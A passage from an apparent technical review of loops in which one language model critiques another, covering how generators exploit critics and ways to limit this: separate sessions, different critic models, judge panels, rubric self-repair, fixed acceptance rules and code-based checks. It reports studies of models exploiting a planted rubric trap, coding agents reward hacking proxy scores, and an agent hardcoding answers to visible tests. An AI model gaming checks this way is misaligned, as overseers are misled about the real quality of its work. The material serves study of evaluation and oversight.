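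A negative result counts only if the test gives a positive result for the planted flaw, with E calculated from the flawed critic's scores. Otherwise, five rounds may be too few for this generator to find any weakness. Lyu and colleagues ran a similar check with a judge built to accept a class of wrong answers. One generator began exploiting the judge at step 150, after it had accepted about 300 such answers. Another generator, which had not been taught any of the patterns, produced only 5 such answers in 76,800 attempts and never exploited the judge.

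A positive result could also arise because the full loop finds the right cause more often and the raters don't give it enough credit. This is easy to check by counting the reports that name the established cause. If the full loop names it in clearly more reports and the human marks don't reflect that, some of the gap between the critic's marks and the raters' was justified, and the result shouldn't count as exploitation until new raters have graded the reports again.

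The other arms would show how the exploitation happens. If E is much larger with comments than with scores alone, comments help the generator find the critic's weaknesses. So far, this has only been inferred from the exposure rule. If misplaced comments produce nearly the same E as the right ones, the generator is mostly learning what the critic's comments have in common across reports. The human marks should also be reported separately, since the reports may have improved despite the exploitation.

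## Changing the loop to limit exploitation

A developer who finds that a loop exploits its critic can correct the critic or, if the loop has written the exploit into a prompt, delete that line. The developer can also leave both models as they are and change how the loop runs, such as what the critic sees, how many rounds there are, or which revisions survive. Most of these changes require extra model calls.

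### Giving the critic a separate history

The simplest change is to open a new session for each review, so that the critic of the delivery reports sees only the newest draft and the rubric. This prevents score drift, but the loop can still exploit the critic.

A new session might also help a critic notice real errors. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with 30 pieces of work (code, documents and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the pieces and reviewed them under four conditions. All figures are percentages, and F1 combines the two middle columns.

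| Review | Planted errors found | Complaints that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same session | 28.3 | 26.2 | 27.1 |
| Second review in the same session | 22.7 | 21.0 | 21.7 |
| New session, with the original request | 21.8 | 27.4 | 23.8 |
| New session, with only the finished piece | 27.1 | 31.5 | 28.6 |

Review in a new session was clearly better than a second review in the old one, but not clearly better than one ordinary self-review. The first version of Song's paper claimed an advantage over all three alternatives. Song later found that most of the complaints recorded for one self-review run appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results file, and excluded that run. Without it, the advantage over one self-review was no longer significant. A new session still takes little enough compute to be worth using, since the critic doesn't have to reread the whole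 conversation, but every condition missed over 70 per cent of the errors.

### Using a different model as critic

Pan and colleagues varied the histories of their essay writer and judge but always used the same model for both. Tanveer (2026) varied the model in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad maths problems, and all four set-ups started from its solutions. If the reviewer rejected a solution, the generator revised it once.

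| Reviewer | Correct at the end | Repaired | Spoiled | Correct answers rejected | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | – | – | – | 668 |
| The same model | 58 | 9 | 3 | 18 of 52 | 2,207 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 64 | 12 | 0 | 1 of 52 | 3,511 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 52 | 1,353 |

Self-review did little harm here only because the generator ignored most of the bad advice. The reviewer rejected 18 correct answers, and the generator changed three of them, all to wrong answers.

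The gain with gpt-oss-20b as reviewer is too large to be luck, but its six-point lead over self-review could be (p = 0.24). It may also have helped because it is good at maths rather than because it comes from another model family. About 16 per cent of its reviews were unreadable and counted as approvals, which lowers its measured rate of false rejections. This set-up used about five times as many tokens as a single answer. Tanveer didn't test whether a vote among five answers would have done as well, although voting beat criticism in Huang and colleagues' maths experiment.

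*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) covers many more combinations, with 132 pairs of different models. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers, which supports choosing a critic unlike the generator. But in both studies the answers could be checked against a key, so the results show which errors a critic misses but not how a loop would exploit the critic over many rounds.

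### Stopping early and capping edits

In several loops the first revision brought most of the benefit. Human marks for GPT-3.5's essays mostly stopped rising after the first revision, and in Constitutional AI the first revision removed most of the harm. A limit of one or two rounds would have saved model calls and left fewer rounds in which to exploit the critic. But it would have stopped GPT-4 before the human marks for its essays rose again towards the end. Developers can't rely on the critic's score to set the limit, because it may keep rising after quality has peaked, as it did in Yang and colleagues' medical run.

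Capping the size of each edit is another way to slow a loop. Wahi's prompt optimizer may normally change two instructions and add one example per round. This makes each change easy to review and limits how fast a prompt fills up with rules about single cases. But as Wahi points out, the cap doesn't limit how much behaviour changes. To limit that, a developer could run the old and new prompts on the same quarters and reject any change that alters too many reports. This requires many more runs and would also block large improvements.

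### Panels of judges

A panel makes exploitation harder if its members have different weaknesses. Suppose the generator puts the stock sentence in 2 per cent of 256 reports, and each critic wrongly accepts such a report 30 per cent of the time. The expected numbers of undeserved approvals are:

| Votes needed | Critics err independently | Critics share the same blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| One critic alone | 1.5 | 1.5 |
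| Two of three | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Three of three | 0.14 | 1.5 |

Requiring all three critics to approve would cut undeserved approvals by about 90 per cent if their errors were independent, and not at all if the critics all made the same errors. The rule can also reject more good reports. If each critic independently accepts a good report 90 per cent of the time, all three accept it only 73 per cent of the time.

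Real judges fall between these extremes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how many independent judges a panel is worth. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For ten judges built from five small open models, ρ was 0.21, so the panel was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The next table compares three panels on 400 pairs of answers where the better answer was known.

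| Panel | Average accuracy of members | ρ | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three strong models come from different companies, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Their vote was about one point more accurate than their average member and took three times as many calls. Adding weaker judges made the errors less alike but didn't make the vote more accurate, so the effective number is a poor guide to accuracy.

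Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found even less independence. Nine judges from seven families classified how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority verdict of 100 human annotators. The panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could raise that only to about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The best single judge outscored the panel on two of three sets of questions (84.2 per cent to 77.7, and 91.2 to 88.7) and scored slightly lower on the other (71.8 to 72.0).

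Kohli needed the human labels to know which judge was best. A developer without labels might pick a bad judge, and a panel gives some protection against that. Still, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar result for grading by rubric, where none of the panels tested was clearly better than its best member.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports more favourable results for using several models. Agreement among them picked correct solutions better than a single verifier did on all seven reasoning benchmarks. However, the verifier was the model that had written the solutions, so some of the advantage may come from using a different model rather than from using several.

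A loop also shouldn't count votes as independent when judges share errors. Ten judges who compare two prompts on 100 reports produce 1,000 votes, but fewer than 1,000 independent observations. In one of Hossain and colleagues' examples, treating votes as independent gave z = 2.03, which is statistically significant, while treating each pair of answers as one observation gave z = 1.52, which isn't. On one type of question, this change made 28 per cent of their resampled comparisons go from significant to not significant. A loop that adopts prompts by pooled votes would therefore adopt some on too little evidence. *JuryProbe* (2026) estimates when judges who agree are likely to have missed the same false claim, and sends those approvals to a check against sources.

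### Letting the model repair its rubric

All of the changes so far keep the rubric fixed. Gallego (2025), in *Specification Self-Correction*, has the model rewrite the rubric before it gives its final answer. The method has four steps:

1. The model writes a draft under the original rubric, which may be flawed.
2. It criticizes the draft, still using that rubric.
3. It sees the task, rubric, draft and critique, and writes a new rubric.
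4. It answers the task again under the new rubric alone.

To test this, Gallego added a trap to rubrics for creative writing. One rubric for a film review rewarded rare words and winding sentences. Below it was code, marked as internal, that assigned the maximum score to any text containing the word "exorbitant". Gallego prompted the model to maximize its score. The table shows the percentage of tasks, out of 48 per model, in which the trap word appeared. The last column is for models that were simply told not to exploit the rubric.

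| Model | First draft | After repairing the rubric | Told not to exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67 | 0 | 35 |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 67 | 0 | 62 |
| o3-mini | 71 | 8 | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 | 8 | 19 |
| Mistral Small | 57 | 0 | 50 |

On average, the rate fell from about 60 per cent to 3 per cent. A judge using the rubric without the trap scored the new answers at least as high as the old ones. Two coding agents were given instructions containing a similar trap. They fell for it in 63 and 75 per cent of tasks at first and in none after rewriting the instructions, though each had only eight tasks. The method takes four model calls for the first answer, but later tasks can reuse the new rubric.

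These traps were easy to remove. The code with the trap word included the words "do NOT release this", and Gallego asked for a new version of the rubric to use with other models. A model could have dropped the code because it was confidential, without recognizing it as a flaw. Gallego also had no control in which the model rewrote the rubric without first writing a draft and a critique, so it isn't clear that those steps helped.

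A subtle flaw would probably survive much more often. Suppose the delivery rubric requires "appropriate context", and the model answers with the stock sentence, then praises it in the second step for meeting the criterion. Neither the draft nor the critique then indicates that the rubric needs changing. If the fault lies in the critic's preferences, no line in the rubric causes it. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical rubrics instead had too few criteria for accuracy and brevity, so the model would have had to identify what was missing. Gallego acknowledges that real flaws may be harder to detect than planted ones. A better test would mix obvious flaws, subtle flaws and sound rubrics, and count how often the model damages a sound one.

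### Acceptance rules that a judge can't overrule

Wahi's prompt optimizer takes some decisions away from models altogether. Before the reviewing model sees a draft, a program rejects any change that

- edits more than two instructions, or five if the diagnosis calls for restructuring,
- adds more than one example,
- tells the model to read files, search the web or run commands, or
- leaves the prompt unreadable to the program or alters the required output format.

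The reviewing model can't reverse a rejection. If a change passes both the program and the reviewer, the system applies it and reruns the training cases. With R as the pass rate, it keeps the change only if

R(new prompt) ≥ R(old prompt).

Otherwise it restores the old prompt. A rejected draft goes back for revision up to three times.

The system also holds out some cases at the start and never shows them to the models that write or review changes. Wahi uses them only for the overfitting warning, which doesn't block a change. Seven of the ten sets of cases were too small to hold any out. In the largest set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. Wahi takes this as evidence that the improvement generalizes, but the held-out gain is only two cases.

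In about fifty iterations, Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversals:

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| Pass rate fell after the change | 6 |
| Change told the model to read files or run commands | 3 |
| Too many new examples | 2 |
| Placeholder replaced the judge's rubric | 1 |
| System passed a test case that nobody can honestly pass | 1 |

At least two of these are weak evidence about bad changes. The models' instructions allowed three new examples while the program allowed only one, so the two drafts with too many examples may have followed those instructions. Some of the six reversals may have undone harmless changes after a chance drop of one case, though the largest drop was far too big to be noise.

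The count doesn't show how much the rules improved the final prompts, because without them the loop might have built on the bad changes or corrected them in a later round. Wahi leaves the comparison with a control optimizer to another paper. The count also leaves out bad changes that the rules let through. The preamble of favoured vocabulary could have been one, since it was a small edit in a valid format that raised the pass rate. The judge can't overrule the format check, but it still affects the pass rate. Deleting the tax rules would also have raised the pass rate, because the label was wrong.

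To measure the benefit of the rules, a developer could run the loop twice from the same prompt, once with a program enforcing the rules and once with the program only recording what it would have rejected. People would then grade the outputs that the two final prompts produce on new cases.

The rules take very little compute. In one run on the largest set, the models that diagnosed, drafted and reviewed changes used about 15,000 tokens, while running the test cases used about 45 million. So the safeguard that takes the most compute is the one that reverses a change when scores fall. None of the rules rejected anything in that run.

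### Running code instead of asking for an opinion

Confident wording can't influence a program that runs code, so such a program seems a natural replacement for a critic. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) tested how well this works when the measured task is easier than the real one. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 each revised code for 100 steps, seeing only the score on the easier task. A separate evaluation measured how well the code did the real task.

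In one set of 43 tasks, the agents wrote faster versions of small programs that run on graphics chips. The proxy score was the speed of the program, and the real goal was to speed up the training of a whole neural network. Some edits, such as turning off a calculation that training needs, improve only the proxy score. The other set had ten problems from programming contests. The agents saw scores for a few test cases, and the real score came from all the test cases.

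In 73.8 per cent of the chip-programming runs and 46.8 per cent of the contest runs, the proxy score improved but the real score did not. For the chip programs, the gap between the two success rates grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100, which is another reason to stop early.

The study calls all of these cases reward hacking, but the 73.8 per cent includes some real speedups that didn't measurably help. A faster program may take up so little of the total training time that the overall gain disappears in measurement noise. In both sets, the proxy score could measure speed correctly and still miss the goal, much as Pham and colleagues' checker correctly marked copied sentences as supported.

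In the study, agents also reviewed their own progress for signs of reward hacking. These weaknesses had no labels, unlike Gallego's traps. The table gives the percentage of runs with reward hacking, averaged over the three models.

| When the agent reviewed its progress | Chip programs | Contest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5 | 44.1 |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6 | 39.8 |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5 | 42.7 |
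| After 20% of steps | 79.9 | 53.6 |
| Whenever the cheap score reached a new high | 59.1 | 64.8 |

Reviewing 15 per cent of steps helped, but reviewing 10 or 20 per cent didn't. This pattern has no obvious explanation, so it may be chance. Reviewing each new high did best on the chip programs and worst on the contest problems.

The same research group then studied larger programs in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026). They gave coding agents 30 tasks, from building a small file reader to building an operating system. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, while hidden tests checked the same features in combination. Most agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many of their programs failed hidden tests.

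One agent asked to write a compiler first produced a real one of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. It later produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97 per cent of them and none of the hidden ones. The loop kept the table because it passed more of the visible tests.

Adding more visible tests helped only sometimes. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap between visible and hidden results for a database program fell from 35 points to 9, though that task had only 11 hidden tests, so each was worth about nine points. For the compiler, the gap grew by 25 points. Fixed rules can close particular loopholes. *Kevin* (2025) trained models to write chip programs, and some copied the reference program they were supposed to replace. Stronger models rewrote the easy operations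 and left the hard ones to the existing library, so the researchers gave no reward to any answer that still called that library's functions.

A loop can also use a hidden score to decide what to keep. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, let a system rewrite an agent's code for eight days. The agent had access to one score while it worked, and the system kept a rewrite only if it did better on a second, hidden score. On 38 chip-programming tests not used for selection, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55 per cent for the original agent to 32 per cent for the last one.

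The hidden score may not have caused the drop in hacking. One rewrite reminded the agent in every coding prompt that hidden data would decide the result, and this alone could have changed its behaviour. Srikanth and colleagues say they can't tell which rewrites reduced the hacking, and they didn't run the same search using the visible score to decide what to keep.

For the delivery reports, a program could check that every figure matches the records and that each suggested cause came before the delays. This would catch invented dates and some false explanations. But a report could pass with dozens of correct figures that don't help the manager, so someone would still have to judge whether it explains the delays.
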